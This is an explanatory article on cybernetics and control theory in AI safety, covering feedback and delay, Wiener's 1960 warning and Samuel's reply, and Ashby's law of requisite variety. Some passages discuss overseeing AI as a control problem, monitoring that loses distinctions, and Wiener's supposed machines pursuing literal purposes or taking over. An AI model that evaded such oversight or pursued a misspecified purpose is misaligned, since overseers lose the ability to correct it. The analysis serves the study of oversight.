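# Cybernetics and control theory in AI safety: feedback, regulation and the good-regulator theorem

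## How a feedback loop works, and what can stop it working

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in machines and living things. The mathematician Norbert Wiener named the field in the 1940s, after wartime work on a device for aiming anti-aircraft guns. According to the Open University's *Machines, minds and computers*, that work convinced him of the importance of feedback, in which the difference between the desired and actual motion becomes a new input that reduces the difference. Control theory is the branch of engineering and mathematics that works out when such corrections succeed. AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, borrows from both fields because overseeing an AI system looks like a control problem, in which people observe what the system does and act to keep it within bounds.

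People used feedback control long before there was a theory of it. Liu and Barabási (2015), in *Control Principles of Complex Networks*, trace the centrifugal governor to 17th-century windmills. James Watt later fitted one to the steam engine. As the engine speeds up, two weights swing outward and reduce its steam supply. James Clerk Maxwell did not publish the mathematics until 1868.

### The parts of a loop

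A room with a thermostat is an example of a feedback loop. The room is the plant, the system that someone wants to keep within bounds. The temperature on the dial, say 20°C, is the set point. A thermometer is the sensor. The controller compares the reading with the set point and switches the heater, the actuator, on or off. Writers in cybernetics often call the controller a regulator. An open window or a patch of sunlight is a disturbance, something the controller does not control that pushes the temperature away from 20°C. *Feedback Systems*, a university textbook (Åström and Murray, 2008), treats this cycle of sensing, computing and acting as the central concept of control.

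A major advantage of feedback is that the controller needs very little information. Its correction depends only on the error, so it makes no difference whether the window or the weather cooled the room. Åström and Murray illustrate this with a cruise control that raises a car's speed from 25 to 30 metres per second. The car reaches the new speed within about five seconds whether it weighs 1,000 kilograms or 3,000, even though the controller is not given the car's weight.

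A thermostat uses negative feedback. When the temperature rises, it reduces the heating, which opposes the rise. A thermostat wired in reverse would turn the heater on in a warm room and make the room warmer still. This is positive feedback, which also makes a microphone howl when it is too close to its own loudspeaker. The howl grows until the amplifier reaches its maximum output. Neither term implies that the feedback is good or bad, and living cells use positive feedback to switch quickly from one state to another.

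A feedback controller can act only after an error has appeared. The psychiatrist William Ross Ashby, in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), gave the example of a water bath with a thermostat. If someone is about to put a cold flask in the bath, the thermostat can't respond until the water has begun to cool. Feedforward responds to the disturbance itself. A heating system with an outdoor thermometer can turn up the radiators when the weather changes, before the room cools. But the designer must know how much heat the room loses for each degree of cold outside. If that figure is wrong, the correction will be too large or too small, and the feedforward system has no way to detect the mistake. Engineers therefore often use feedforward and feedback together.

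Ashby also argued that feedback can never be perfect, because the controller learns about disturbances only through their effect on the outcome. If it held the outcome exactly constant, it would get no information about the disturbances. Small errors therefore have to occur so that the controller can prevent large ones. This is tolerable when harm builds gradually. As Ashby noted, an animal passes through many stages of dehydration before it dies of thirst, and can drink at any of them. When the first error is fatal, feedback on that error is useless, and protection has to come from acting on the threat before it causes the error. This limit is a concern for anyone worried about an AI failure that allows no second attempt.

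### Why delay matters

Accurate information can still wreck a loop if it arrives late. Let x(t) be the number of degrees by which the room is too warm at step t. At each step the controller removes a fraction k of the error, but the reading it uses is d steps old:

x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t−d)

If a controller acts without delay and corrects by k times the error, each step multiplies the error by 1 − k. At k = 0.5, an error of 10 degrees falls to 5 and then to 2.5. At k = 1, one step removes the error. At k = 1.5, the correction overshoots, so the error goes to −5 and then to 2.5, but it still shrinks towards zero. The error grows with each step only when k is above 2.

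Suppose the room has been at its set point for some time, and a disturbance makes it 10 degrees too warm at step 0. The table shows the error from then on.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1, no delay | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| k = 1, delay 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 | −10 | −10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | −10 | −10 |
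| k = 1, delay 2 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | −10 | −20 | −20 | −10 | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| k = 0.5, delay 2 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 0 | −5 | −7.5 | −7.5 | −5 | −1.25 | 2.5 |

The correction strength that is ideal without delay makes the temperature swing endlessly when the delay is one step, and swing more and more widely when it is two. In the third row, the controller does nothing for two steps because the old readings still show the room at its set point. Then three readings of 10 arrive in a row, and the controller corrects each in full. It removes 30 degrees to correct an error of 10, leaving the room 20 degrees too cold. With the same delay, halving k makes the swing shrink, but slowly, with successive peaks of 10, 7.5, about 5.6 and about 4.1 degrees.

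Levin and May (1976) and Kuruklis (1994) found the exact boundary. *The asymptotic stability of $x_{n+1}-x_{n}+Ax_{n-k}=0$* (Matsunaga, 1999) restates their result and extends it to systems with two variables. In the notation used above, the error dies away if and only if k is greater than 0 and less than 2·cos(dπ/(2d+1)). The upper limit on k is therefore 2 with no delay, 1 with a delay of one step, about 0.62 with two steps and about 0.15 with ten.

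In the one-step case, substituting x(t) = zᵗ into the equation gives z² − z + k = 0, whose two roots have the product k. If k is positive but no more than 1/4, both roots lie between 0 and 1, and the error shrinks without swinging. If k is above 1/4, the roots are a complex pair, each of size √k, so the error swings, and the swings shrink exactly when k is below 1.

For long delays, the limit is close to π/(2d+1), so doubling the delay roughly halves how strongly the loop can correct and remain stable. Weaker correction makes recovery slower. A designer can avoid this tradeoff by shortening the delay or by predicting. Åström and Murray point out that a good thermostat turns the heater off a little before the room reaches the set point, because heat already on its way will warm the room the rest of the way.

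*Stability Region for Logistic Difference Equations* (2015) gives the same limit for a model of an animal population whose growth depends on how crowded it was some generations earlier. If the growth parameter is 0.8, a slightly disturbed population returns to equilibrium when crowding acts at once or one generation late, but not when it acts two generations late. *IGT-OMD* (2026), a machine learning paper on learning from delayed feedback, derives the same equation with a constant error added to each correction. A correction strength of at most 1/(2d) is enough to keep that process stable, but it settles at a fixed distance from the right answer. Similarly, a thermometer that reads one degree too high makes a heating loop hold the room steadily at 19°C instead of 20°C.

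The room in these examples stays as it is when the controller does nothing. If a plant's errors grow by themselves, the correction must also have a minimum strength, so a narrower range of strengths works. This matters in the arguments that advanced AI cannot be controlled.

### State, controllability and observability

The state of a system is the set of quantities that, together with whatever acts on the system from now on, determines what it will do next. For a car on a straight road, the state is its position and speed. Position alone is not enough, because a parked car and a speeding one can be at the same spot. Once the position and speed are known, the car's earlier journey does not help predict its motion.

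A system is controllable if the available inputs can bring it from any state to any other. Liu and Barabási use the example of balancing a stick on the palm. For a nearly upright stick with its weight at the top, the sideways acceleration of the top is (g/L)(x − u), where x is the position of the top, u is the position of the hand, L is the length of the stick and g is the strength of gravity. If the top is to the right of the hand, it accelerates to the right and the stick falls. Moving the hand further right than the top reverses the acceleration and brings the stick back. One input, the position of the hand, is therefore enough to control both the position and the speed of the top. A pencil is harder to balance than a broom because a smaller L makes it fall faster, while the person's reactions are no quicker.

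A system is observable if an observer can work out its state from its known inputs and its outputs over time. A passenger who sees only the speedometer can work out how far the car has travelled but not where it is, because the same readings fit every starting point. Roadside distance markers alone would be enough to work out both position and speed.

Controllability and observability depend on the actuators and sensors as much as on the plant. *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* treats both as properties of channels, asking what a controller can bring about through a given actuator and which states someone can estimate through a given sensor. Either channel can fail while the other works. Ashby's examples include a driver behind a rain-covered windscreen, who can steer but not see, and a ship whose rudder has stuck. Even when both channels work, a regulator needs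 enough different responses to match the disturbances, which Ashby made exact in the law of requisite variety.

### Measuring how well a regulator does

Much of the later theory measures success by entropy, a quantity that Claude Shannon introduced into the study of communication in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). Entropy expresses how uncertain an outcome is. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then

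H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

and the unit is the bit. A fair coin has two outcomes of probability 1/2, which gives exactly 1 bit. For a coin that lands heads nine times in ten the sum is about 0.47 bits, since a person who always guesses heads will seldom be wrong. A coin with two heads has an entropy of zero. For a given number of outcomes, entropy is greatest when all are equally likely.

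The steadier the room's temperature, the lower its entropy. If the temperature is equally likely to be at any of eight levels, its entropy is 3 bits, and if a thermostat always holds it at one of them, its entropy is zero. But the entropy is also zero in a room that is always at 5°C, because the formula doesn't include the set point. A result about minimum entropy is therefore about how predictable the outcomes are, and showing that they are the desired ones takes a separate argument.

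### Where people sense and correct a language model

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train it on a huge body of text to predict the next token. People then rate or compare its answers, and a second program, called a reward model, learns to predict their preferences. Reinforcement learning, a method of trial and error, adjusts the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Before release, developers and outside testers run evaluations, which are tests for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour. After release, companies monitor the model's activity, and users, journalists and public authorities report incidents. People sense what the model does through these ratings, evaluations, monitoring and reports. They correct it by training it further, blocking some of its outputs, restricting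 who may use it or withdrawing it.

*When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) describes the rating stage in control terms: the language model is the plant, people's ratings are the feedback signal, and reinforcement learning is the controller. The comparison is fair, but it leaves out the set point, where the analogy is weakest. No instrument measures honesty or harmlessness, so the raters' judgments have to serve as both the measurement and the standard. This loop also acts on the model only during training. After release, correction depends on monitoring, incident reports and decisions inside a company, which is much slower, and the model may meanwhile be doing things that nobody is measuring.

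The phrase "AI control" also refers to a separate line of research on containing models that their own developers do not trust. The use of cybernetics and control theory in AI safety depends on two broader questions. The first is how much information oversight needs in order to work, how quickly it needs that information, how many possible responses it must have, and how good its model of the overseen system must be. The second is whether AI systems are enough like the systems the theory was developed for.

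According to Liu and Barabási, a full control analysis requires an accurate map of how a system's parts connect, the laws by which they interact, and the values of the parameters. Biologists usually lack at least one of these; in 2015 the available maps covered less than a fifth of the potential interactions between proteins in human cells. The developer of a language model has all three exactly for the model's computation, but has no short description of how they produce the model's behaviour, or of the people and software that behaviour affects. Liu and Barabási also argue that many control problems can be solved without complete knowledge. Cruise control is one such problem, but it has only one number to hold steady and an agreed way to measure it.

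## 1948–1960: Wiener's warning about machine purposes, and Samuel's reply

### Purpose as feedback

Wiener worked on an anti-aircraft device that had to predict where an aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The project failed, as the historian Andrew Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, but it led Wiener to describe purposeful behaviour in terms of negative feedback.

Wiener developed the idea with Julian Bigelow, who had worked on the device, and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) called behaviour purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed to a goal. A clock does not qualify because, though orderly, it has no final condition to reach. A gun does not qualify either, because a soldier can just as well fire it at random. A torpedo that steers towards its target does qualify, because signals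 from the target correct its course.

Scientists distrusted teleology, the explanation of things by their purposes, because it seemed to need a cause that comes after its effect. Feedback removes this difficulty. A homing torpedo's turns can be explained by the signal it is receiving at the time, without reference to the later collision.

Rosenblueth and his co-authors also described how feedback fails. When a patient with damage to the cerebellum lifts a glass of water to drink, the hand swings more and more widely until the water spills. A badly damped machine overshoots its target in the same way. A snake striking at a frog can't correct its aim mid-strike, because the strike is over before a signal could travel from its eye to its brain and on to its muscles, so it has to aim correctly before it starts. Wiener's 1960 warning was, in effect, that people could be in the same position with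 their own machines, unable to correct them in time.

In *Cybernetics* (1948), Wiener extended the account to computing, information theory, psychology and psychiatry. On this account, a machine can have a purpose without a mind or a will.

### Wiener's argument of 1960

In December 1959 Wiener lectured to the American Association for the Advancement of Science in Chicago, and *Science* printed an adapted version the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). He began the paper by rejecting the common reassurance that a machine can produce only what its makers put into it.

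His evidence was a program at IBM that played checkers (draughts). Such a program gives each possible move a score, which in simplified form looks like this:

score = w₁·(pieces gained) + w₂·(mobility) + w₃·(command of the board)

The simplest machine keeps the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ fixed and plays the move with the highest score. Its opponents soon find its play rigid. A learning machine periodically reviews the record of past games, works out which weights best fit the games that ended in a win, and uses those weights when it resumes play. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, a checkers program could clearly beat the person who had written it. The programmer chose what to measure and how the machine would learn, but the games determined the weights, so someone could understand every line of the program and still not know how it would play after learning from more games.

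Wiener accepted that people might eventually be able to understand anything a machine does, but he worried that they would understand it too late, after the machine had finished the task, like a driver who sees a wall only when the car is about to hit it. Human action is itself a feedback process, he argued, so the power to stop a machine is useless to people who lack the information to know when to stop it. Similarly, a patient with ataxia may have healthy muscles but be unable to stand up because they cannot sense where their limbs are.

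Wiener's industrial example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. The owner may go bankrupt from a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The surplus is the rate of production multiplied by the delay, so a faster factory leaves more unsaleable bottles unless the owner finds out sooner. At 100,000 bottles a day, a figure chosen here for illustration, a six-month delay leaves about 18 million.

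The last part of Wiener's argument is that the factory does exactly what its program specifies. He illustrated this with stories in which magic grants wishes literally. In W. W. Jacobs's *The Monkey's Paw*, a man wishes for £200 and receives it as a payment from the factory where machinery has just killed his son. Wiener's real-world example was a learning machine that decides when to launch weapons. Nobody could train it on real wars, because fighting enough of them would probably wipe out humanity. It would have to learn from a war game, and if the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival.

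Even the checkers programs had a mild form of this defect. They were clumsy at finishing a won game because they used the same strategy throughout. Counting pieces is a good guide for most of a game, but it becomes less useful near the end, when few pieces are left and the main task is to move them into position.

The article's most famous sentence follows from these steps. If people cannot effectively interfere with a machine once it has started, because it acts too fast and irrevocably, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

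Later writers often quote only the second half of this sentence, leaving out the important condition in the "if" clause. The purpose has to be right in advance only where correction would come too late. Someone who sets a thermostat too low can correct the mistake after feeling cold. Wiener's argument therefore allows two remedies, which are to specify the purpose correctly or to keep enough understanding and speed to intervene. He asked for the second as well, writing that understanding of machines should develop in step with their performance.

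The article is weaker where it compares intelligent machines to slaves. Wiener wrote that a clever Greek slave must often have dominated his less intelligent Roman master. He argued that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together, so as machines improve, the takeover that the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler foresaw comes nearer. But the slave had interests of his own before he was enslaved, and Wiener did not explain what in a machine would correspond to them. The bottle factory example does not depend on the comparison, because the factory ruins its owner while obeying completely.

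### Samuel's refutation

Newspapers reported the warning, and some presented Wiener as a new and better-educated Butler, according to Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer*. Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written the company's checkers program, replied in *Science* on 16 September 1960. Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel* reproduces the central passage of his reply.

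Samuel wrote that "a machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic," and that it has no will. Any intentions it seems to have, he argued, are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones that it derives from them by rules the programmer has set. It can do nothing until someone has told it how to proceed. Samuel thought that anyone who disagrees must either believe in magic or believe that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

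Samuel's reply is a good answer to Wiener's comparison of machines with slaves. Nothing in a checkers program resembles a wish to be free of its programmer, and Wiener gave no reason to think that faster or cleverer programs would develop one.

Wiener and Samuel made different claims about originality. Samuel was right that his program's play followed entirely from its instructions and its games. But Wiener had to show only that the programmer could not foresee the play, and Samuel's experience supports this. Grace Solomonoff, in *Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in Artificial Intelligence, 1956*, notes that Samuel's program eventually played better than he did. Its learned weights are an example of Samuel's "subsidiary intentions". He had written the rules for deriving them but did not know their values in advance.

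Samuel's argument about will does not address the problem of speed, since a fast machine can do great damage without a will. It also strengthens the problem of literal purposes, because a machine that only carries out instructions will carry out the mistakes in them too. Wiener returned to the subject in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964). *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem*, an essay on what it means to control technology, summarises the conditions he gave there for a game-playing machine to beat its designer. None of them involves a will: all the legal moves must be knowable, a clear criterion must rank them, and the machine must be able to adjust its moves to score higher.

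Samuel's choice between magic and a mechanical humanity also leaves out a third possibility, which the 1943 paper had already described. A torpedo pursues a target by ordinary physical causes, whether or not people have free will.

Samuel did not change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the subject "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Nearly twenty years later, Samuel (1981) drafted comments on a paper that Wiener had written in 1952, when he was much calmer about automation than he later became. Samuel thought the paper's conclusion was still valid: the danger of machines lay not in an independent will but in "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". He called the later Wiener almost paranoid and accused his followers of blaming the computer for human failings, though he admitted that computers had developed far beyond what Wiener expected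 in 1952.

By then Wiener and Samuel disagreed about little except blame, and Wiener, too, could blame people. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview with U.S. News & World Report, he described the danger of machines getting the upper hand as essentially one of "intellectual laziness". The owner of the bottle factory needs a correct instruction or an early warning whether the fault lies with the machine or with whoever programmed it.

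### How artificial intelligence separated from cybernetics

When Wiener and Samuel argued in *Science*, the people building learning programs were already forming their own field. In 1955 John McCarthy, a young mathematician at Dartmouth College, had proposed a summer workshop on what he called artificial intelligence. In a review of the essay collection *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, he recalled that he chose the name partly to escape association with cybernetics. He thought its focus on analog feedback, which works with continuously varying quantities, was misguided. He also wanted to avoid having to accept Wiener as a guru or argue with him.

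McCarthy (1987) gave a further reason in *The Dartmouth Conference*. He and Claude Shannon had been collecting papers for a volume with the deliberately modest title *Automata Studies*, and he found many of them pedestrian. He wanted a name for the workshop that stated the goal openly.

Judging by the participants' notes, the split seems to have been gradual rather than a result of the workshop in the summer of 1956. Ray Solomonoff's list of attendees includes Samuel and three leading figures in cybernetics, Bigelow, Ashby and the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch, but not Wiener. Ashby gave a talk on his homeostat, an electromechanical device that changed its own connections until it became stable. Solomonoff recorded the objection that the device kept no memory of earlier solutions, so it took just as long to solve the same problem a second time. About three to eight people attended on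 a typical day. McCarthy remembered no real joint work, and those already studying machine intelligence mostly carried on as before.

The favoured method did change. McCarthy recalled that the workshop was the first to publicly emphasise programming computers rather than building special machines, and that neither Wiener nor Ashby thought in those terms. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon presented the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems by searching through sequences of symbolic steps. Marvin Minsky, another of the organisers, moved soon afterwards from neural networks (simple connected units loosely modelled on brain cells) to symbolic methods.

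The boundary between AI and cybernetics became firmer in the 1960s. *Conjoined Twins*, a Communications of the ACM column on the history of computing, describes how the leaders of AI excluded some of the topics the field had inherited from cybernetics. They defined AI around symbol manipulation, and neural networks became less prominent. According to Newell, researchers working on continuous systems ended up in electrical engineering departments, while AI researchers ended up in computer science.

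Early AI was therefore largely about reasoning, and much less about acting on a changing world. A program that proves theorems has no plant to keep within bounds and no disturbances to resist. Someone can check the proof before anyone relies on it, and a slow check does no harm. If the researcher states the wrong theorem, the result is only a useless proof. The danger in Wiener's argument comes from actions that nobody can check or reverse in time, and the field's standard problems involved few of these.

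AI researchers probably had reasons besides the split for paying the warning little attention. Few computers then controlled anything dangerous, and Samuel, who knew more about learning programs than almost anyone, thought the fear was baseless.

AI researchers later returned to the methods they had set aside. *On AI vs/as cybernetics* cites a remark by the machine learning researcher Michael Jordan that Wiener's programme, with its ties to statistics, pattern recognition and control, has come to dominate under McCarthy's term, "artificial intelligence". Modern systems learn most of their behaviour from data, as Samuel's checkers program learned its weights, so Wiener's first premise now applies to AI in general.

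Later writers also made Wiener's argument, often without naming him. According to *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem*, each generation of engineers since the 1940s has rediscovered the problem and proposed much the same solution: state more carefully what the machine is to do, predict what could go wrong, and limit the damage. In *Norbert Wiener's Paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, a contributor to the online forum LessWrong was struck by how closely the 1960 article matched arguments on the forum, where people had been discussing AI risk for years.

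The computer scientist Stuart Russell, the best-known recent proponent of Wiener's argument, quotes Wiener's sentence about purposes in *Human Compatible* (2019). Russell doubts that anyone can write down a complete and correct purpose in advance. He proposes building machines that remain uncertain about what people want and treat human behaviour, including attempts to switch them off, as evidence of it.

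## 1956–1958: Ashby's law of requisite variety

Wiener warned that people might not be able to correct a machine in time, while Ashby asked how many different corrections a regulator must be able to make. He defined a thing's variety as the number of distinct states it can take, and his law of requisite variety sets the minimum variety a regulator needs. He published the law in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* in 1956 and returned to it in the 1958 paper *Requisite Variety and Its Implications*, which Springer reprinted in 1991.

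### Ashby's game

Ashby presented the law as a game for two players. One player, standing for the disturbance, picks a row of a table. The other, standing for the regulator, sees the row and picks a column. The entry where the row and column meet is the outcome.

In the version below, a room starts between 1 and 9 degrees too warm, and a cooler can remove 0, 1 or 2 degrees. The entries show how many degrees too warm the room still is afterwards.

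| Disturbance | Remove 0 | Remove 1 | Remove 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **1** | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | 2 | **1** | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | **1** |
| 4 | **4** | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | **4** | 3 |
| 6 | 6 | 5 | **4** |
| 7 | **7** | 6 | 5 |
| 8 | 8 | **7** | 6 |
| 9 | 9 | 8 | **7** |

If the disturbance is 5, the cooler can leave the room 5, 4 or 3 degrees too warm. If it follows the entries in bold, it removes 1 degree and leaves 4, the same outcome as for a disturbance of 4 or 6. The nine disturbances then produce only three outcomes, 1, 4 and 7.

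No strategy can produce fewer than three outcomes. A number never appears twice in the same column, so with three columns it can appear at most three times. One outcome can therefore cover at most three rows, and nine rows need at least three outcomes. In general, if a table has r rows and c columns and no column contains a repeat, at least r/c different outcomes will occur. Adding responses lowers this minimum, or as Ashby put it, "variety can destroy variety". A cooler with two responses would leave at least five outcomes, and it would need nine responses to always produce the same one.

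Ashby stressed that the law is a fact about tables and does not depend on experiment, so no new device can overturn it. But the proof does not show whether a real situation has a table of this kind, which is an empirical question.

### The law in bits

Counting outcomes treats a rare disturbance the same as a common one. Ashby also proved a version that uses entropy and so takes account of how often each disturbance occurs. If the disturbance determines the response, then

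H(outcome) ≥ H(disturbance) − H(response)

The proof relies on the same condition as before, that different disturbances give different outcomes when the response is fixed. Once the response is known, the outcome is therefore at least as uncertain as the disturbance. The disturbance determines the response, so learning the response reduces uncertainty about the disturbance by exactly H(response) bits, to H(disturbance) − H(response). Learning the response cannot make the outcome more uncertain, so H(outcome) must also be at least H(disturbance) − H(response).

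If the nine disturbances in the table are equally likely, their entropy is log₂ 9, or 3.170 bits. The strategy in bold uses each of the three responses equally often, so their entropy is log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits. The minimum entropy of the outcomes is the difference, 1.585 bits, which is the entropy of three equally likely outcomes.

In Ashby's general formula, only the part of the response's entropy that depends on the disturbance can reduce the uncertainty of the outcome. If the cooler picks its response at random, the responses still have an entropy of 1.585 bits, but the outcomes have an entropy of about 3.37 bits, more than the 3.17 bits left by a cooler that does nothing.

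A regulator is in this sense a communication channel, and Ashby linked his law to the tenth theorem in Shannon's 1948 paper. Shannon imagined an observer who compares the message sent over a noisy line with the message received and sends corrections over a second line. Suppose the noisy line carries 1,000 binary digits a second and flips one in a hundred at random. About ten digits a second are wrong, and identifying them for the receiver takes about 81 bits a second. If the second line carries less, some errors will remain. Ashby compared the noise to the disturbance and the correction line to the regulator. The message is a constant in this comparison, because the regulator is meant to keep the outcome the same.

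*What is a Systems Approach?* (2008) calls the law a restatement of Shannon's theorem. This slightly overstates the similarity, because Shannon also proved that a correction channel with enough capacity can remove almost all the errors, which Ashby's law does not guarantee.

One of Ashby's exercises applies the limit to a general who faces ten enemy divisions, each able to manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. Ten signallers report to the general, each sending 60 letters a minute for eight hours at 2 bits a letter, for a total of 576,000 bits a day against the enemy's ten million. Even with perfect intelligence, the general can dictate only 500 bits a minute for 12 hours, or 360,000 bits a day. Complete regulation is therefore impossible if every difference between manoeuvres calls for a different order, though in a real war many differences would not.

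### What the law does not settle

The strategy in bold produces the fewest outcomes, but it leaves the room 4 degrees too warm on average. A cooler that gets as close to the set point as it can reduces the average to 3.1 degrees, but produces eight different outcomes instead of three. Ashby therefore judged a regulator by whether it keeps the outcome within an acceptable set. Someone has to choose that set, and the choice affects how much variety the regulator needs. If only one outcome is acceptable, nine disturbances need at least nine responses, but if three are acceptable, three responses may be enough. Ashby noted, without enthusiasm, that lowering one's standards is always one way to make regulation possible.

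Having enough variety does not guarantee success either. In another of Ashby's exercises, a butler expects one of three dinner guests but does not know which. Mr A drinks only sherry or wine, Mrs B only gin or brandy, and Mr C only red wine, brandy or sherry. The cellar contains whisky, gin and sherry, so the butler can give Mrs B gin and either man sherry. A cellar with fifty kinds of whisky would have far more variety but would suit none of the guests. In Ashby's table of nine disturbances and three responses, the theoretical minimum is three outcomes, but the regulator can do no better than five. This is partly because one row gives the same outcome whatever the regulator does, and no other row contains that outcome.

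The butler also needs only two drinks for three guests, because sherry suits two of them. This breaks the condition that no outcome may repeat within a column. Outcomes also repeat within a column in a version of the first table where sunshine, visitors or cooking can each make the room 1, 2 or 3 degrees too warm, and the cooler can remove 1, 2 or 3 degrees. This version again has nine disturbances and three responses. Each row below stands for three disturbances, one for each cause.

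| Room too warm by | Remove 1 | Remove 2 | Remove 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (any cause) | **0** | −1 | −2 |
| 2 (any cause) | 1 | **0** | −1 |
| 3 (any cause) | 2 | 1 | **0** |

Now the cooler can bring the room back to its set point every time. Ashby allowed for such cases with an extra term. If each outcome occurs k times in its column, and V is variety measured in bits, then

V(outcome) ≥ V(disturbance) − V(response) − log₂ k

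Here k is 3, so the minimum is 3.170 − 1.585 − 1.585, which is zero.

In an extreme case, one response can counter every disturbance. If it is 20°C outside, opening the windows for long enough brings the room back to 20°C however warm it was. Some protection requires no response at all, as when a tortoise's shell makes many different blows and bites negligible.

*The Law of Requisite Variety*, by Francis Heylighen and Cliff Joslyn on Principia Cybernetica Web, calls this kind of protection buffering. They point out that a common, stronger version of the law, in which a controller always needs at least as much variety as the disturbances, does not hold in general. Their counterexample is a bacterium that can only increase or decrease the rate of its random movements, yet finds food and avoids poisons in a complicated environment.

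The stronger version is nevertheless widespread. Gershenson (2014), in *Requisite Variety, Autopoiesis, and Self-organization*, writes that an active controller must have as much variety as the thing it controls. His example is a robot that installs four kinds of screw and so must distinguish four situations, or six if two more kinds are added. That is right if every kind needs different treatment, but if the same tool and motion work for two of the six kinds, the robot needs only five responses.

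Cody, Shadab and colleagues (2022), in *Core and Periphery as Closed-System Precepts for Engineering General Intelligence*, apply a similar version of the law to AI engineering. They give the minimum variety of outcomes as the environment's variety minus the regulator's, or zero if that is negative. For the second cooler, this formula gives 1.585 bits, but the true minimum is zero.

Counting disturbances differently can rescue the stronger version. In *A Formal Definition of Scale-Dependent Complexity*, Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam (2025) define the environment to include only states that require distinct responses. Under this definition, the second cooler faces three disturbances rather than nine, and three responses match them. But the count is then hard to establish, because it depends on what the available responses do. *What is a Systems Approach?* describes the method of counting disturbances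 as the key assumption behind any real application of the law.

Switching off a machine is like opening the windows, because the same response works whatever the machine was about to do. So the number of things an AI system might do does not determine how many responses its overseers need. This matters for the later claim that Ashby's law rules out human control of AI. Overseers need more varied responses when switching the system off would come too late or when people cannot do without it.

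### Cutting variety and amplifying it

Organisations face far more variety than any manager can handle personally. In *Brain of the Firm* (1972), the British management theorist Stafford Beer argued that organisation exists to implement Ashby's law. His two remedies were to attenuate (reduce) the variety that reaches the regulator and to amplify the variety of the regulator's responses.

Managers attenuate variety when they read monthly totals instead of every invoice, or ask to hear only about exceptions. An AI company does the same when software flags a small fraction of a model's conversations for its staff to read. But a summary can leave out a difference that calls for a different response. Suppose the cooler in the first table is told only whether the disturbance is in the group 1 to 3, 4 to 6 or 7 to 9. It must then respond in the same way to every disturbance in a group, so it cannot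 reduce the number of outcomes below seven. If the groups are instead 1, 4 and 7; 2, 5 and 8; and 3, 6 and 9, it can reduce the number to three, the minimum. Both groupings give the cooler the same number of bits, but only the second preserves the distinctions needed for the strategy in bold.

Cutting the variety of the disturbances themselves is safer. A company that gives an AI system no access to the internet does not need a response to everything the system might do there. Sometimes the variety is already smaller than it looks. Ten independent dangers, each equally likely to be present or absent, have a variety of 10 bits, but if they always come in pairs, they have only 5. Ashby thought that when a regulator's capacity is fixed, the only hope is to discover constraints of this kind.

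Amplification works through staff, standing rules and machines. Without it, one person's capacity to regulate is severely limited. Ashby applied the law to Hitler's control over Germany and concluded that it amounted to "just 1 man-power, and no more". This may be right about what a dictator can decide directly, but subordinates also observe and respond to things that the dictator never hears about. In his closing chapters, Ashby explains how regulation in stages can achieve much more than one person could alone.

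Ashby illustrates the amplification of selection with a water bath whose temperature needs correcting 100 times a day for a year. Each correction is a choice between warming and cooling, or 1 bit, so the year requires 36,500 bits. If the owner can build a thermostat with 1,000 bits of choices, those choices produce 36,500 bits of correct selection, an amplification of about 36 times. Similarly, twenty mechanics could not adjust the temperature and humidity of 2,000 rooms by hand, but they may be able to maintain air conditioners that do.

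This does not break the law. A crane driver lifts a heavy load with a light touch on a lever because the engine supplies the power. Similarly, each air conditioner gets its information about the temperature directly from its room, not through a mechanic. The law still applies to the air conditioners, which need enough different responses to counter the disturbances they meet.

The mechanics or the owner still have to select the right machine, and Ashby considered how long that could take. Finding one particular atom among about 10⁷³ would be hopeless even if someone checked a million atoms a second. But if they could ask each second which half of the remaining atoms contained it, the search would take just over four minutes. Choosing the settings for a machine with 50 inputs, each with 25 possible settings, is a problem of roughly this size. If each input affects a separate part of the machine,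 the designer can set them one at a time, with at most 1,250 trials. The designer can't do this if every part affects every other.

Ashby thought that much of problem solving, and perhaps all of it, consists of selecting the right answer from a set of possibilities, so amplifying selection would amplify intelligence. He asked whether people could use their present powers to build a regulator "of much more than human capacity" to deal with the ills of society. His arithmetic supports the possibility, but the same process amplifies bad choices just as much. A thermostat built with the wrong set point, for example, will keep correcting towards the wrong temperature all year. Amplification therefore makes the first selection more important, and Wiener had the same concern about purposes.

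### Matching variety at each scale

In *Multiscale variety in complex systems* (2004), the complex-systems scientist Yaneer Bar-Yam observed that Ashby's law takes no account of a regulator's components or how they must act together. A group can have plenty of variety and still be unable to do a job that its members must do together. Bar-Yam proposed that a regulator must match the variety of its environment at every scale.

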